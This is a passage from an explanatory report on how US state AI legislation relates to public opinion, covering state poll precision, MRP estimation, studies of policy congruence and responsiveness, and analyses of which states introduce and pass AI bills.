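CHIP50's high share of unsure answers is partly due to how it asked the question. Quinnipiac, which finished interviewing three days before CHIP50 began, found that only 16% of respondents had no opinion on whether the government was doing enough. In Annenberg's surveys the figure was 1%. People probably choose "not sure" more often when an online form lists it as an answer than when a live interviewer asks them to pick a side. CHIP50 may therefore give a more realistic estimate of how many people have a firm view.

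A sample of 21,000 averages only about 420 respondents a state. For a share near 50%, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 420, or 2.4 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of about ±4.8 points. Weighting, which corrects for groups that answer surveys less often, widens that margin. If CHIP50's weights reduced precision as much as Annenberg's did, the margin would be about ±6 points. States with fewer respondents than average have wider margins.

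Chance alone would therefore produce large apparent differences between states. If all fifty states held the same opinion and each had 420 respondents, the highest and lowest results would still typically differ by about 11 points before weighting and about 14 after. Missouri and New York may well differ, but their positions at opposite ends of the list are weak evidence that they do.

The finding that all fifty states lean the same way is much stronger. If a state's residents were evenly split between the two worries, its sample would be as likely to lean one way as the other. Since all fifty samples lean the same way, the lead is real in nearly every state, unless the online sample was skewed the same way everywhere.

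### Estimating state opinion from national polls

National polls have far fewer respondents per state. Annenberg's summer survey had 1,320, an average of 26 per state, and a sample of 26 would have a margin of error of about ±18 points. Political scientists usually get state estimates from such surveys with *multilevel regression and poststratification* (MRP), which uses the answers of similar people in other states to make up for the small state samples.

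*Bounding MrP* (Marbach 2026) describes the method in two steps. First, the researcher uses the national survey to fit a statistical model that predicts a person's answer from characteristics such as age, education and state. Second, the researcher uses the model to predict the average answer of each group of people in a state who share these characteristics, and averages these predictions, weighting each group by its share of the state's population. In symbols, θ = Σ πy, where θ is opinion in the state, π is a group's share of the population, y is its predicted average answer, and the sum runs over all groups.

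This simplified example uses two invented states, party as the only characteristic, and Annenberg's summer figures for the share of people who think the government has done too little.

| Group | "Too little" regulation | Share of a Democratic-leaning state | Share of a Republican-leaning state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 80% | 55% | 35% |
| Independents | 61% | 10% | 10% |
| Republicans | 58% | 35% | 55% |
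| **Estimate for the state** | | **70.4%** | **66.0%** |

For the Republican-leaning state, the sum is 0.35 × 80 + 0.10 × 61 + 0.55 × 58 = 66.0.

The "multilevel" part lets a state's estimate differ from what its population would predict, but only as far as the data justify. Suppose 26 people in the Republican-leaning state answered the survey and 15 of them (58%) said "too little", eight points below the estimate of 66%. With so few people, most of that difference is probably chance. The model therefore compares the typical real difference between states with the sampling error in this one. If real differences are about three points, their variance is 3² = 9, while the sampling variance is roughly 86. The weight on the state's own respondents is then 9 / (9 + 86), or about 0.09, and the estimate falls by less than a point, to 65.2%. If 420 people from the state had answered in the same proportions,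 the sampling variance would be about 5, the weight would be 0.63, and the estimate would fall to about 61%. A real model makes these adjustments for all the groups and states at once.

The example also shows why states end up so close together. Democrats and Republicans differ by 22 points, but two states with quite different electorates differ by only 4.4 because each contains plenty of both. Other characteristics may separate states even less. Annenberg's figures by age range only from 64% to 74%, and the youngest and oldest adults are both above the average, so a young state and an old one can have almost the same result. A four-point difference is hard to see on a map of fifty estimates that are each uncertain by five or six points. Party could therefore have a modest effect even though CHIP50's estimates show no visible red-blue pattern. Comparing the average red state with the average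 blue one would be more likely to detect it.

When states differ this little, MRP gives little weight to each state's own respondents, so its estimates mostly reflect the make-up of the state's population. If the model includes party, a researcher who finds that AI laws are correlated with estimated opinion may only have found that they are correlated with the number of Democrats. The researcher could not then tell whether opinion or party explains the laws.

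Marbach notes that party is among the strongest predictors of opinion, but censuses rarely record it. They also publish only some combinations of the characteristics they do record. Researchers often fill the gaps by assuming that characteristics are related in every state as they are nationally. They usually ignore the uncertainty this adds, so their published margins of error are too narrow. Marbach instead calculates the highest and lowest estimates that fit the published census tables. In a test on Swiss referendums, these bounds were narrow enough to separate areas of high support from areas of low support.

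No one appears to have published MRP estimates of opinion on AI regulation for the fifty states. CHIP50's sample would suit the method well, since it is about 16 times the size of Annenberg's.

### Polls of particular states

Several pollsters have instead questioned larger samples in a few states. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 adults in California in June and July 2025. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about ±2.4 points before weighting, half the margin for CHIP50's average state. Doing the same in all fifty states would take about 80,000 interviews.

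Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people in a national sample and in six states: Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Nationally, about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, and 62% thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home. Toscano and Stone also described five harms and asked whether the company responsible should face major fines. Support for fines was 70% when a chatbot had persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 69% when an AI system had shut down a power plant, and 43% when it had given a student wrong answers.

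Support for liability in the six states was within a few points of the national figure, and mostly above it. The institute campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws and had an interest in showing that Republican states want regulation. It says it tried to word the questions neutrally, and CHIP50's results point the same way. Five of the six states are Republican and the sixth is competitive, so the survey can't show how they compare with strongly Democratic states.

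*On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a survey of 19,564 adults conducted in May and June 2026. The survey included at least 600 people in each of 11 competitive states and at least 400 in each of 28 competitive congressional districts. The program had asked a national sample the same questions in February.

| Proposal | National support | Lowest state or district | Highest state or district |
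|---|---|---|---|
| New federal agency to monitor and regulate AI | 80% | 75% | 83% |
| Government test for new AI that makes critical decisions | 78% | 71% | 85% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 74% | 58% | 77% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 86% | 82% | 91% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 82% | 77% | 88% |
| International treaty on large-scale AI | 77% | 70% | 84% |
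| Treaty against weapons that fire without human command | 79% | 69% | 84% |

Support was above half in every state polled, among both Republicans and Democrats. Support for a new agency ranged over eight points across the 39 samples, which is about what chance would produce with samples of this size even if opinion were identical in every state. The 19-point range in support for audits is too wide for that, so states seem to differ on some specific rules.

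Three features of the surveys favour agreement. Respondents read an explanation of each proposal before answering, so the results show what people think after some reflection, which may differ from what they would tell a legislator unprompted. The programme recruited them from opt-in online panels. It also picked its topics because earlier polls had consistently found majorities in both parties. The full series covers more than 100 policy questions on 15 subjects, all chosen this way, so agreement between the parties is not peculiar to AI. That agreement has not been enough to turn most of the other policies into law either, as most of the policies in the series were still pending in Congress.

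### When every state leans the same way

A researcher can test whether opinion explains why some states regulate AI and others don't only if opinion differs between states. All fifty lean the same way on the general question of whether AI needs more regulation, and the real differences between them may be only a few points. If so, opinion can explain only a small part of any large difference in what states do.

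Random error in the opinion measure Y* makes responsiveness harder to detect, because it pulls the estimated slope β in the equation Y = α + βY* + e toward zero. Suppose that true opinion varies across states with a standard deviation of three points (a variance of 9), and that each state has 420 respondents. Sampling error adds a variance of about 6 before weighting and about 10 after it. The estimated slope would then be only about 9 / (9 + 10) of the true slope, so legislatures could be responding to voters about twice as strongly as estimated. With fifty states, the estimate might not be distinguishable from zero.

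Comparing years has a similar problem. In 2018, 82% of people polled already wanted AI carefully managed, but most state AI bills date from 2023 or later, so a change in support for regulation is unlikely to explain their timing. A rise in the issue's salience could, but pollsters have measured that much less well.

Public opinion may also affect laws in a way that comparing states cannot detect. As in the example of the ten states and the chatbot rule, responsiveness is zero whether all legislatures follow a shared majority or all ignore it.

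## How closely and how fast states follow opinion on other subjects

Political scientists have compared state laws with state opinion on dozens of older subjects, from abortion to the minimum wage. Their results give a baseline for AI laws, indicating how often a state's policy normally matches what most of its people want and how long the law normally takes to reflect a change in opinion.

### How often policy matches the majority

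Lax and Phillips estimated opinion in each state with MRP and found that states matched the majority only half the time. They studied 39 policies in eight areas: gay rights (eight policies), law enforcement (six), abortion, health care and electoral reform (five each), immigration and education (four each), and gambling (two).

Salience, term limits for legislators, and *legislative professionalism* (a combination of legislators' pay, staff and time in session) had the largest influence on how closely policy matched opinion. Lax and Phillips also found that policy responded too strongly to general ideology and party. On specific issues, laws tended to be to the left of what residents wanted in liberal states and to the right in conservative ones.

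In *The democratic deficit on salient issues*, Hare and Monogan re-examined seven of the 39 policies, again using MRP, with 2014 surveys that asked 1,000 people about each policy. The table gives the average support across states for the more popular position and the share of states whose policy matched their own majority.

| More popular position, 2014 | Average support | States that matched their majority |
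|---|---|---|
| No teaching of pupils in their native language | 84% | 80% |
| No driving licences for undocumented immigrants | 73% | 80% |
| Public health insurance for children in a family of four earning $60,000 | 52% | 66% |
| Legal medical marijuana | 74% | 46% |
| Employers must check workers' immigration status through the federal E-Verify system | 86% | 38% |
| In-state university fees for undocumented immigrants' children | 63% | 34% |
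| Legal doctor-assisted suicide | 61% | 22% |

On the two policies with the best match, most people wanted the state not to do something, so the law already matched their view if the legislature had never acted. On the last four, most people in all or nearly all states wanted a change in the law, and on average only 35% of states had the policy their majority wanted. Regulating AI also requires legislatures to pass something, so 35% is a better comparison for AI than the overall figure of one half, though it comes from only four policies.

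A large majority in favour of a policy was not always enough for a state to adopt it. Medical marijuana had majority support in all fifty states. Of the 18 states where it was most popular, 16 allowed it, but only seven of the other 32 did. Support averaged 74%, so the tipping point for this policy was probably near three-quarters. Support for assisted suicide was lower, and only five states allowed it although 44 had majorities in favour.

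E-Verify is the closest of the seven policies to AI regulation because it puts a duty on employers and large majorities in every state supported it. Only 19 states required it, even counting those that required it only of public employers, and they were spread evenly from the most supportive states to the least, so congruence was low and responsiveness was close to zero. A similar result for AI rules on companies would not be unusual.

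Organised opposition may explain some of these mismatches. In Hare and Monogan's statistical model for 2014, policy was less likely to match majority opinion in states where powerful interest groups opposed the majority's position. The 2008 estimate was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance. Legislative professionalism made a match more likely in the 2008 data but had almost no effect in 2014, and term limits had no clear effect in either year. Lax and Phillips's results on institutions may therefore not hold for every set of issues.

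### Change over six years

Across the seven policies, congruence rose from 42% in 2008 to 52% in 2014. Over the same years, the *New York Times* published 35% more stories about the health policies that Lax and Phillips had studied and 26% more about the immigration policies. This fits the idea that attention brings policy closer to opinion. But Hare and Monogan chose these issues because attention to them had risen, so they could not test whether congruence improved less on issues that had not gained attention. They acknowledge that some other factor may have caused the rise in congruence.

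States were also slow to abandon existing policies. A state with the liberal version of a policy in 2008 had about 21 times the odds of having it in 2014 as an otherwise similar state without it. After accounting for this inertia, Hare and Monogan found that the states that changed policy tended to have larger majorities in favor of the change. The evidence is modest, because the estimate is only about 1.7 times its standard error.

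Congruence can also change when opinion shifts and the law does not. In 2006, about half the states had majority support for assisted suicide, and in 2014, 88% did. Few legislatures had legalized it, so congruence on this policy fell noticeably, even though it rose across the seven policies as a whole.

### How long a change in opinion takes to become law

Data from two points in time are a weak basis for measuring speed. *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Caughey and Warshaw 2017) covers every year from 1936 to 2014. It draws on about 1.5 million answers to poll questions on more than 300 policy issues, according to MIT News' *People power*. Caughey and Warshaw used the answers to measure how liberal each state's public was in each year, separately for economic and social issues, and compared the results with how liberal the state's policies were.

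A model of this process makes this year's policy depend on last year's policy and last year's opinion. In its simplest form, for one state:

Yₜ = α + ρYₜ₋₁ + βY*ₜ₋₁ + e

Here Y is policy and Y* is opinion, as before, and t is the year. The new term, ρ, is the share of last year's policy position that persists into this year. If ρ is zero, last year's policy has no effect on this year's, and if it is close to one, policy barely changes from year to year. Researchers usually also control for fixed differences between states and for national events in each year, so that they don't mistake a permanently liberal state or a nationwide shift for responsiveness.

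The coefficient β measures only the first year's response. Suppose opinion rises by one unit and stays there. Policy rises by β in the first year. In the second year it keeps ρ times that gain and adds another β, for a total of β + ρβ, and the additions continue, each smaller than the last. Policy stops moving when this year's value equals last year's. At that point the change in policy, ΔY, satisfies ΔY = ρΔY + β, which gives a long-run effect of:

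ΔY = β / (1 − ρ)

After n years, a fraction ρⁿ of the effect is still to come. The half-life is the number of years until half the effect has arrived, so ρⁿ = 0.5 and n = ln 0.5 / ln ρ.

If, for example, β = 0.05 and ρ = 0.9, a one-unit rise in opinion moves policy by 0.05 in the first year, 0.095 by the second and 0.5 in the long run. The half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 years. A researcher who looked only at the first year would see a tenth of the final effect and might conclude that the legislature had ignored the public.

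| ρ | Long-run effect | Half-life | Effect after 2 years | Effect after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 × β | 3.1 years | 36% | 89% |
| 0.90 | 10 × β | 6.6 years | 19% | 65% |
| 0.95 | 20 × β | 13.5 years | 10% | 40% |

Caughey and Warshaw found that the liberalism of a state's public predicts later changes in its policy on both social and economic issues, more strongly on social ones. The response is gradual, and large policy shifts build up from small steps over many years. In the model, β is small and ρ is close to one. A state can therefore look unresponsive over a single two-year session even if it is quite responsive over a decade.

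Hare and Monogan's figures, which come from a different kind of data, allow a rough check on the model's half-life. The share of policies that did not match the majority fell from 58% to 48% in six years. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would halve in about 22 years. This differs from the model's half-life because opinion moved during those years, creating some mismatches and removing others. Even so, it suggests that policy takes decades to catch up with opinion.

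Researchers are unlikely to be able to measure ρ for AI laws soon. Estimates of ρ that allow for fixed differences between states are too low, and the error is larger when there are fewer years of data. The economist Stephen Nickell published a formula for this bias in 1981. It implies that a true ρ of 0.9 would be estimated at about 0.87 from a record as long as Caughey and Warshaw's, which would shorten the apparent half-life from 6.6 years to about five. With only four years of data, the estimate would be about 0.34 and the apparent half-life less than eight months. State AI bills became numerous only in 2023, so a researcher who fitted the model to AI laws today would probably conclude that legislatures respond many times faster than they do.

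### Whether legislators adapt or voters replace them

Public opinion can change the law in two ways. Voters can elect different people, which political scientists call *selection*, or the people already in office can change what they do, which is called *adaptation*. Adaptation can happen in any session, but selection has to wait for an election and for the winners to take office.

Caughey and Warshaw favour adaptation, in which officials adjust to public opinion, because party control carried only a fraction of opinion's effect on policy. If selection were the main route, a more liberal public would change the laws by electing more Democrats, and the link between opinion and policy would nearly vanish once researchers accounted for which party was in control. A summary of their later book, *Dynamic Democracy*, in the Niskanen Center's *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public*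 adds that officials also follow opinion between elections, partly because they fear losing the next one.

Matsusaka, in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, used the roll-call votes and referendum results described earlier and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He classed most of the laws as progressive or conservative, and did the same for each legislator based on their general voting record. Legislators voted with their district 92.9% of the time when their ideology agreed with the district's view of the law, but only 27.9% of the time when the two conflicted.

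Most of these conflicts arose when voters departed from their usual side on one issue, as when a Republican district favours a higher minimum wage, and their legislator did not follow. Legislators and their districts had the same general leaning about 88% of the time, both when the vote matched district opinion and when it didn't, so most conflicts were not caused by a district electing someone from the opposite side.

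Fear of losing office made little difference. Legislators in competitive districts were no more likely to vote with their constituents than those in safe ones, and legislators in their last permitted term voted much like other legislators. Misjudging opinion does not fully explain their votes against constituents either. In 1996, for example, Alaskans voted to ban a form of aerial wolf hunting. Less than four years later the legislature passed a law to allow it again, by 14 to 5 in the senate and 27 to 11 in the house, and voters rejected that law in 29 of the 40 house districts.

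District opinion still affected votes. A legislator ideologically opposed to a law had a 20% chance of voting for it if 40% of the district supported it, 35% at 50% support and 50% at 60% support. If the same slope continued beyond the range of most of the districts studied, 80% support would raise the chance to about 80%. Some AI rules have that much support in polls, though people answering a poll have thought less about the details than voters have after a referendum campaign.

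News coverage seemed to matter too, but the evidence for it was weaker. Legislators' votes matched opinion in their district 17 percentage points more often on laws that had made the front page of the state's leading newspaper than on laws the paper had not covered. When Matsusaka compared votes by the same legislator, the difference fell to about five points and was no longer statistically significant.

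The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Caughey and Warshaw tested for a change in which party holds power, so if a Democrat replaces another Democrat who is less keen on regulation, their method counts the result as adaptation. Matsusaka looked only at final votes, but legislators can adapt earlier, by choosing which bills to file or by letting one out of committee. The laws he studied had all provoked petitions, so they were more contentious than most. When voters repealed a law, only 49% of legislators' votes had matched their district's opinion, compared with 80% when voters upheld it.

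The larger uncertainty is whether AI is an ideological subject at all. Matsusaka's main result depends on classifying laws as progressive or conservative, and he left out the few that he could not classify. Some AI rules, such as bans on sexual deepfakes, might also be impossible to classify this way. If so, legislators would have less reason to override their constituents, and other influences, such as lobbying, could matter more.

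### Ballot measures

Citizens in some states can bypass the legislature and put a law on the ballot, but the evidence is mixed on whether this brings policy closer to opinion. Caughey and Warshaw found that direct democracy did not affect how strongly policy responded to changes in opinion. *Responsiveness without Representation* (Simonovits, Guess and Nagler, 2019) compared, in dollars, the minimum wage people wanted with the one they had, and found that the gap was substantially smaller in states with direct democracy.

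Both results can be right, because a ballot measure can bring a state's minimum wage close to what residents want without making the state react faster the next time they change their minds. The minimum wage also suits a ballot measure better than most AI rules would, since it is a single number that voters can compare with their own pay.

### When opinion follows the law or its leaders

All these studies could overstate responsiveness if government also influences public opinion. Hare and Monogan cite work by Jacobs and Shapiro and by Lenz, who argue that politicians lead opinion and that many voters adopt the positions of leaders they already support. Opinion and law would then match because the public had changed its views. Hare and Monogan say they cannot rule this out with only two years of data.

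Caughey and Warshaw use earlier opinion to predict later policy, which rules out the possibility that a law passes and the public then comes to like it. But leaders could still shape opinion before a law passes. If a governor campaigns for chatbot rules throughout 2026, wins people over and signs the rules in 2027, this would appear as responsiveness in their model because opinion moved before the law. To detect this, a researcher would need to know what leaders were saying before the polls changed.

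Opinion can also react against policy. In what political scientists call the *thermostatic model*, people compare what they have with what they want, and their demand for more is the difference:

R = Y* − Y

Suppose that, on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, people in one state want AI rules at level 8 and have level 7, while people in another want level 4 and have level 2. A poll asking whether there should be more regulation would find less demand for it in the first state, even though people there want stricter rules overall. Demand is lower because the first state's laws, which are already stricter, are closer to what its people want.

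Many polls on AI ask this kind of question. The Annenberg and Quinnipiac questions about whether government has done enough, and CHIP50's about whether it will regulate too little or too much, measure R rather than Y*. If states satisfy the demand for rules, the share of people who want more regulation could fall in the states that act. A comparison of laws with polls would then show a weak or even negative link, although legislatures had done what people asked. Polls that name a specific rule, as the Program for Public Consultation's did, avoid most of this problem, because support for a rule need not fall once it is law.

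The meaning of a poll question can also change over time. Average support for insuring children in families earning $60,000 rose from 36% in 2007 to 52% in 2014, and Hare and Monogan attribute the rise largely to inflation and changing views of how far that income goes. AI has changed far more than that since 2018, so agreement that year that it needed careful management is weak evidence of support for any rule on chatbots or AI agents.

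### Applying long averages to a new issue

Caughey and Warshaw's measure summarizes many policies, so it can move a little every year, whereas a state either has a particular law or doesn't. The closest equivalent for a single law is a small yearly chance that each state will enact it. If every state without the law had a 10% chance of enacting it each year, 27% of states (13 or 14) would have it after three years and half would have it after 6.6 years, the same half-life as ρ = 0.9. The 10% is only an illustration, but by this standard of gradual change, a law that reaches a dozen states within three years is not spreading slowly.

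Some long-run evidence suggests that AI laws could come faster than the historical average. Caughey and Warshaw found stronger responsiveness after 1972 than before, especially outside the South, so an average for the whole period understates recent responsiveness. AI is also a new issue, so states have no old statutes to repeal and few agencies whose staff are used to existing rules.

Other evidence suggests slower change. MIT News reports that the researchers separated economic from social issues because states have less freedom to set economic policy. Rules for AI developers resemble economic regulation, and the companies they cover operate in every state. Inertia also delays new rules as much as it delays changes to old ones.

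How easily voters can judge an issue may matter most. Hare and Monogan distinguish *easy issues*, on which people can form a view without much background knowledge, from hard ones. Studies have found that state policy follows opinion on easy issues such as the death penalty and gay rights. Gray and colleagues found that policy on universal health insurance, a hard issue, depended less on what the public wanted and more on what officials and other elites wanted.

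AI includes both kinds. Most people can judge a fake sexual image of a real person without knowing how the software works, but few have a view on how a developer should test a model for dangerous abilities. If the older pattern holds, deepfake laws should follow opinion more closely than frontier-model laws, which place safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. In 2025, deepfake bills passed about four times as often as other AI bills, but this could also be because companies had less reason to fight them.

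## Which states act on AI, and whether opinion explains it

Several research teams have studied which kinds of state write AI bills and which pass them. They have tested party control, wealth, age, unemployment and the example of neighbouring states as explanations. None has included a direct measure of what each state's residents think about AI, so the results are better evidence about those explanations than about public opinion.

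### How event history analysis works

The standard method for such questions is *event history analysis*, which models when each state adopts a policy based on the state's characteristics and what other states have done. Berry and Berry introduced it to the study of state policy, according to *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018), and researchers usually apply it to one policy at a time.

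The researcher builds a table with one row for each state in each year. The last column is 0 until the year the state adopts the policy, when it becomes 1. The state then leaves the table, because it cannot adopt the same policy for the first time twice. Here are the rows for two invented states:

| State | Year | Unified Democratic control | Neighbour has an AI law | Enacts its first AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
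| A | 2019 | Yes | No | 0 |
| A | 2020 | Yes | No | 1 |
| B | 2019 | No | No | 0 |
| B | 2020 | No | No | 0 |
| B | 2021 | No | Yes | 0 |

The model estimates the *hazard*, h, which is the chance that a state without the policy adopts it in a given year:

log(h / (1 − h)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a characteristic of the state in that year, and each β shows how strongly that characteristic is associated with adoption. For example, if 10% of the remaining states act in a typical year and the coefficient on unified Democratic control is 0.7, Democratic control roughly doubles the odds of adoption, because e^0.7 is about 2. The odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the chance of adoption from 10% to 18%.

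The method uses data from the years when a state did not act as well as the years when it did, and it allows a state's characteristics to change over time. The model could include public opinion as another variable, with a value for each state in each year.

### The first AI laws

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, applied this method to the earliest AI laws. They used NCSL's list as of late August 2022. The list held 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, and 27 of them had become law. They tested 15 characteristics, including income, education, party control and the size of the state's economy. One version of the model dropped a state from the data after its first AI law, while the other kept it in so it could adopt more. They also examined which states introduced AI bills, whether or not the bills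 passed.

| Characteristic | Link with enacting AI laws | Link with introducing AI bills |
|---|---|---|
| State unemployment rate | Negative | Negative |
| National inflation rate | Negative | Negative |
| Unified Democratic control | Positive but weak | None found |
| Donald Trump's share of the presidential vote | None found | Negative |
| Governor's party | None found | None found |
| Legislature's average ideology | None found | None found |
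| Legislative professionalism | None found | None found |
| AI law in a neighbouring state | None found | None found |
| AI law in an ideologically similar state | None found | None found |

Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid AI bills in hard times because voters may see AI as a threat to jobs, but they did not test this explanation. Their inflation measure is also the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. It can help explain why states acted in one year and not another, but not why Colorado acted and Wyoming did not.

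Unemployment does differ between states, but it peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short. The model accounts for a steady trend over time but not for a single unusual year, so its estimated effect of unemployment could actually be an effect of the pandemic. In several of the team's models, legislators' votes also showed the opposite pattern, with support for AI bills more likely when unemployment and inflation were higher.

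The link with Democratic control was weak and met only a loose statistical standard (p < 0.1). A characteristic with no real effect would meet that standard about one time in ten, so with 15 characteristics in the model, one or two would be likely to meet it by chance.

There are also too few laws for the null results to mean much. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events for each characteristic in such a model. This one had 27 laws for 15 characteristics, or fewer than two each, and the version that counted only first laws had fewer still. The model could have missed a moderate effect of a neighbour's law. It also counts Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota as having declined to act in 2018, 2020 and 2022, when their legislatures held no regular session.

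The outcome combines different kinds of AI law, such as those that set up a task force and those that restrict facial recognition, although these may have different supporters and opponents.

The study also predates most state activity on AI. Its bill list ends three months before ChatGPT's release, and in 2025 alone legislators filed at least five times as many bills as the list contains. Parinandi told Grossmann (2025), in *Making AI policy*, a Niskanen Center podcast interview, that the study was "already dated" and that he expected states to copy one another more in the years ahead.

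In newer data, a state is more likely to enact AI laws when its neighbours have done so, according to a preliminary finding in UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. The researchers drew on NCSL's database, discarding nearly 400 bills that had nothing to do with AI and keeping 1,116 from 2020 to 2025, of which 175 had become law. But at least 40 states had passed an AI law by the end of that period, so nearly every state had a neighbour with one. Unless the model separates the influence of neighbours from the general rise in AI laws, the finding could simply reflect that rise.

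### How legislators voted

Parinandi and colleagues also studied more than 1,700 votes that individual legislators cast in 32 final votes on AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Two coders read each bill and marked it as consumer protection if it guarded the public against misuse of AI or promoted equal opportunity. They included a Colorado bill on government use of facial recognition in this category, but not a Utah bill creating an AI partnership between universities and companies.

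On consumer-protection bills, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for Democrats and 84% for Republicans. Conservative legislators were also less likely to vote yes, even after controlling for party. On the other AI bills, neither party nor ideology had a clear effect. The party gap on consumer protection is modest, since most Republicans voted yes too. It probably understates disagreement between the parties, because bills that one party strongly opposes often never reach a final vote.

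Matsusaka found that legislators mostly vote according to their ideology when it conflicts with their district's view, so it matters whether AI is an ideological subject. Consumer-protection rules for AI already seemed to divide legislators along ideological lines before 2023. If Matsusaka's pattern holds for AI, a conservative legislator whose voters want such rules may still vote against them.

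The parties' disagreement over AI also seemed to be growing. Parinandi and colleagues measured it with a party-unity score, which rose faster for AI votes than for votes on other subjects. By 2022 the average AI vote scored higher than the average vote overall. But the trend comes from only about eight AI votes a year, and the score is hard to interpret. The formula in the paper's footnotes compares the size of each party's majority but ignores which way each party voted, so a vote with every Democrat in favour and every Republican against would score zero. If the team used the formula as printed, a rising score means that one party was splitting while the other stayed united.

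### Trump's vote share as a stand-in for opinion

Parinandi and colleagues' closest measure of public opinion is Trump's share of the vote in each state. They reason that Trump may have gained support from people hurt by economic change, so his vote might reflect public hostility to the growth of AI. If so, states that voted heavily for him should have introduced more bills to restrain AI, but they introduced fewer AI bills of all kinds. The simpler reading is that Trump's vote share measures how Republican a state is.

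People in Republican states do not generally oppose AI rules. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring 2026 survey, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, an article by a team of pollsters in the Cobb County Courier, reports that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation. The pollsters found no significant effect of party after adjusting for age, education, ideology and other characteristics, though adjusting for ideology removes much of what separates the parties. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a poll that found large majorities for such measures in both states, which Trump won.

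Trump's vote share is therefore a poor measure of opinion on AI. The model also includes the legislature's ideology and Democratic control, which are closely related to Trump's vote share, so the separate effect of each of the three is hard to estimate. The null result for vote share's effect on enactment is not evidence that state legislatures ignore public opinion on AI.

### Combinations of party, wealth and age

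The two Brookings studies cover the period after ChatGPT and use *qualitative comparative analysis* (QCA). Unlike event history analysis, which estimates the separate effect of each characteristic, QCA looks for combinations of characteristics that occur with an outcome. Several combinations can lead to the same outcome. The researcher first scores how fully each state meets each condition, such as having a high income, and then looks for the simplest combinations that the states with the outcome share.

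*Coverage* and *consistency* measure how well a combination fits. Coverage is the share of states with the outcome that also have the combination, and consistency is the share of states with the combination that also have the outcome. Suppose 20 states file many AI bills, 15 are young and Democratic-leaning, and 12 are in both groups. Coverage is 12 of 20, or 60%, and consistency is 12 of 15, or 80%.

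In a January 2026 study, Denford and colleagues found that two combinations of state traits were associated with introducing many AI bills. The first, with coverage between 50 and 75%, was a Democratic-leaning electorate and a younger population. The second was high income and a Democratic governor. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington fit both, Nevada and Virginia fit only the first, and Connecticut and Massachusetts fit only the second. Low activity was associated with a Republican-leaning electorate, an older and poorer population, or an older population combined with a Republican governor.

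Denford and colleagues conclude that states need both the capacity to act and the political appetite for it. Bills that protect individuals from AI were common only in Democratic-leaning states with high incomes and high poverty, such as California and New York, while bills on how AI should be governed depended more on wealth.

The study reports coverage but not consistency, so it is hard to tell how many states break each rule. Texas is one exception, because it leans Republican but was among the five states with the most AI bills in 2025. The study also gives two different periods for its 385 bills, as noted earlier, and the choice of period affects comparisons between states. Texas had two regular sessions between January 2023 and October 2025, while most states had three. If the bills all come from 2025, Texas and those states each had one session.

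The conditions leave out population and each legislature's general output. A legislature that files many bills on every subject will probably file many on AI, so part of the pattern may reflect how legislatures work. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, ranked 43 states by legislative professionalism and counted their AI bills for 2023 and 2024. Democrats controlled six of the ten most professional legislatures, and Republicans controlled eight of the ten least professional. California, Massachusetts and New York all had professional legislatures, Democratic control and many AI bills, so the effects of party and professionalism cannot be separated in those states. Virginia is more informative because it ranked fifth in AI bills despite having divided party control and ranking 33rd in professionalism.

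The companion study, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), followed 386 bills after their introduction, up to October 20, 2025. Legislatures had passed 44 of the 114 bills on AI governance (38.6%), compared with 15.5% of those on transparency and a still smaller share of those on protecting individuals. Richer and better-educated states had higher failure rates, while states with stronger business conditions had fewer failures.

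The researchers suggest that technology companies in rich states may persuade legislators to stall bills that Democratic voters favour. That would fit the interest-group explanation, but they call it speculation and have no data on lobbying. Their categories are also uncertain, because they count 80% of transparency bills as still active in late October 2025, when most legislatures had finished for the year. About half the states do not carry bills over to the next year, so many of the "active" bills there had probably died. The six conditions also allow 64 combinations for only fifty states, so a pattern could easily fit a few states by chance.

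### Who files bills and who signs them

A count for the Consumer Federation of America seems to contradict the Brookings finding. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) used Vanderbilt University's database of AI legislation, which listed 1,065 bills active in 2025 as of August 11. States that Trump won in 2024 accounted for 42% of the bills but 62% of the 219 that governors had signed.

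Trump won 31 of the 50 states, or 62%, and those states had passed the same share of the laws. Dividing the totals by the number of states shows why the two findings are consistent.

| AI bills active in 2025, to August 11 | 31 states Trump won | 19 other states |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | 448 | 617 |
| Bills signed | 136 | 83 |
| Share of bills signed | 30% | 13% |
| Bills per state | 14.5 | 32.5 |
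| Laws per state | 4.4 | 4.4 |

On average, the 19 other states filed more than twice as many bills, as the Brookings study would predict, but passed the same number of laws. Dawson and colleagues found a similar partisan imbalance among sponsors. They had counted 260 bills by June 2025. Democrats introduced 173, Republicans introduced 84, and only three had sponsors from both parties.

Winters and Weiland's cutoff date of August 11 somewhat favours the Trump states, because California's legislature was still in session and went on to enact many of its AI laws that autumn. Brennen counted 38 more AI laws nationally in the second half of 2025. Even if all 38 came from the 19 other states and were missing from the database, the Trump states' share would fall only to 53%, but the other states would have passed an average of 6.4 laws each, compared with 4.4 in the Trump states.

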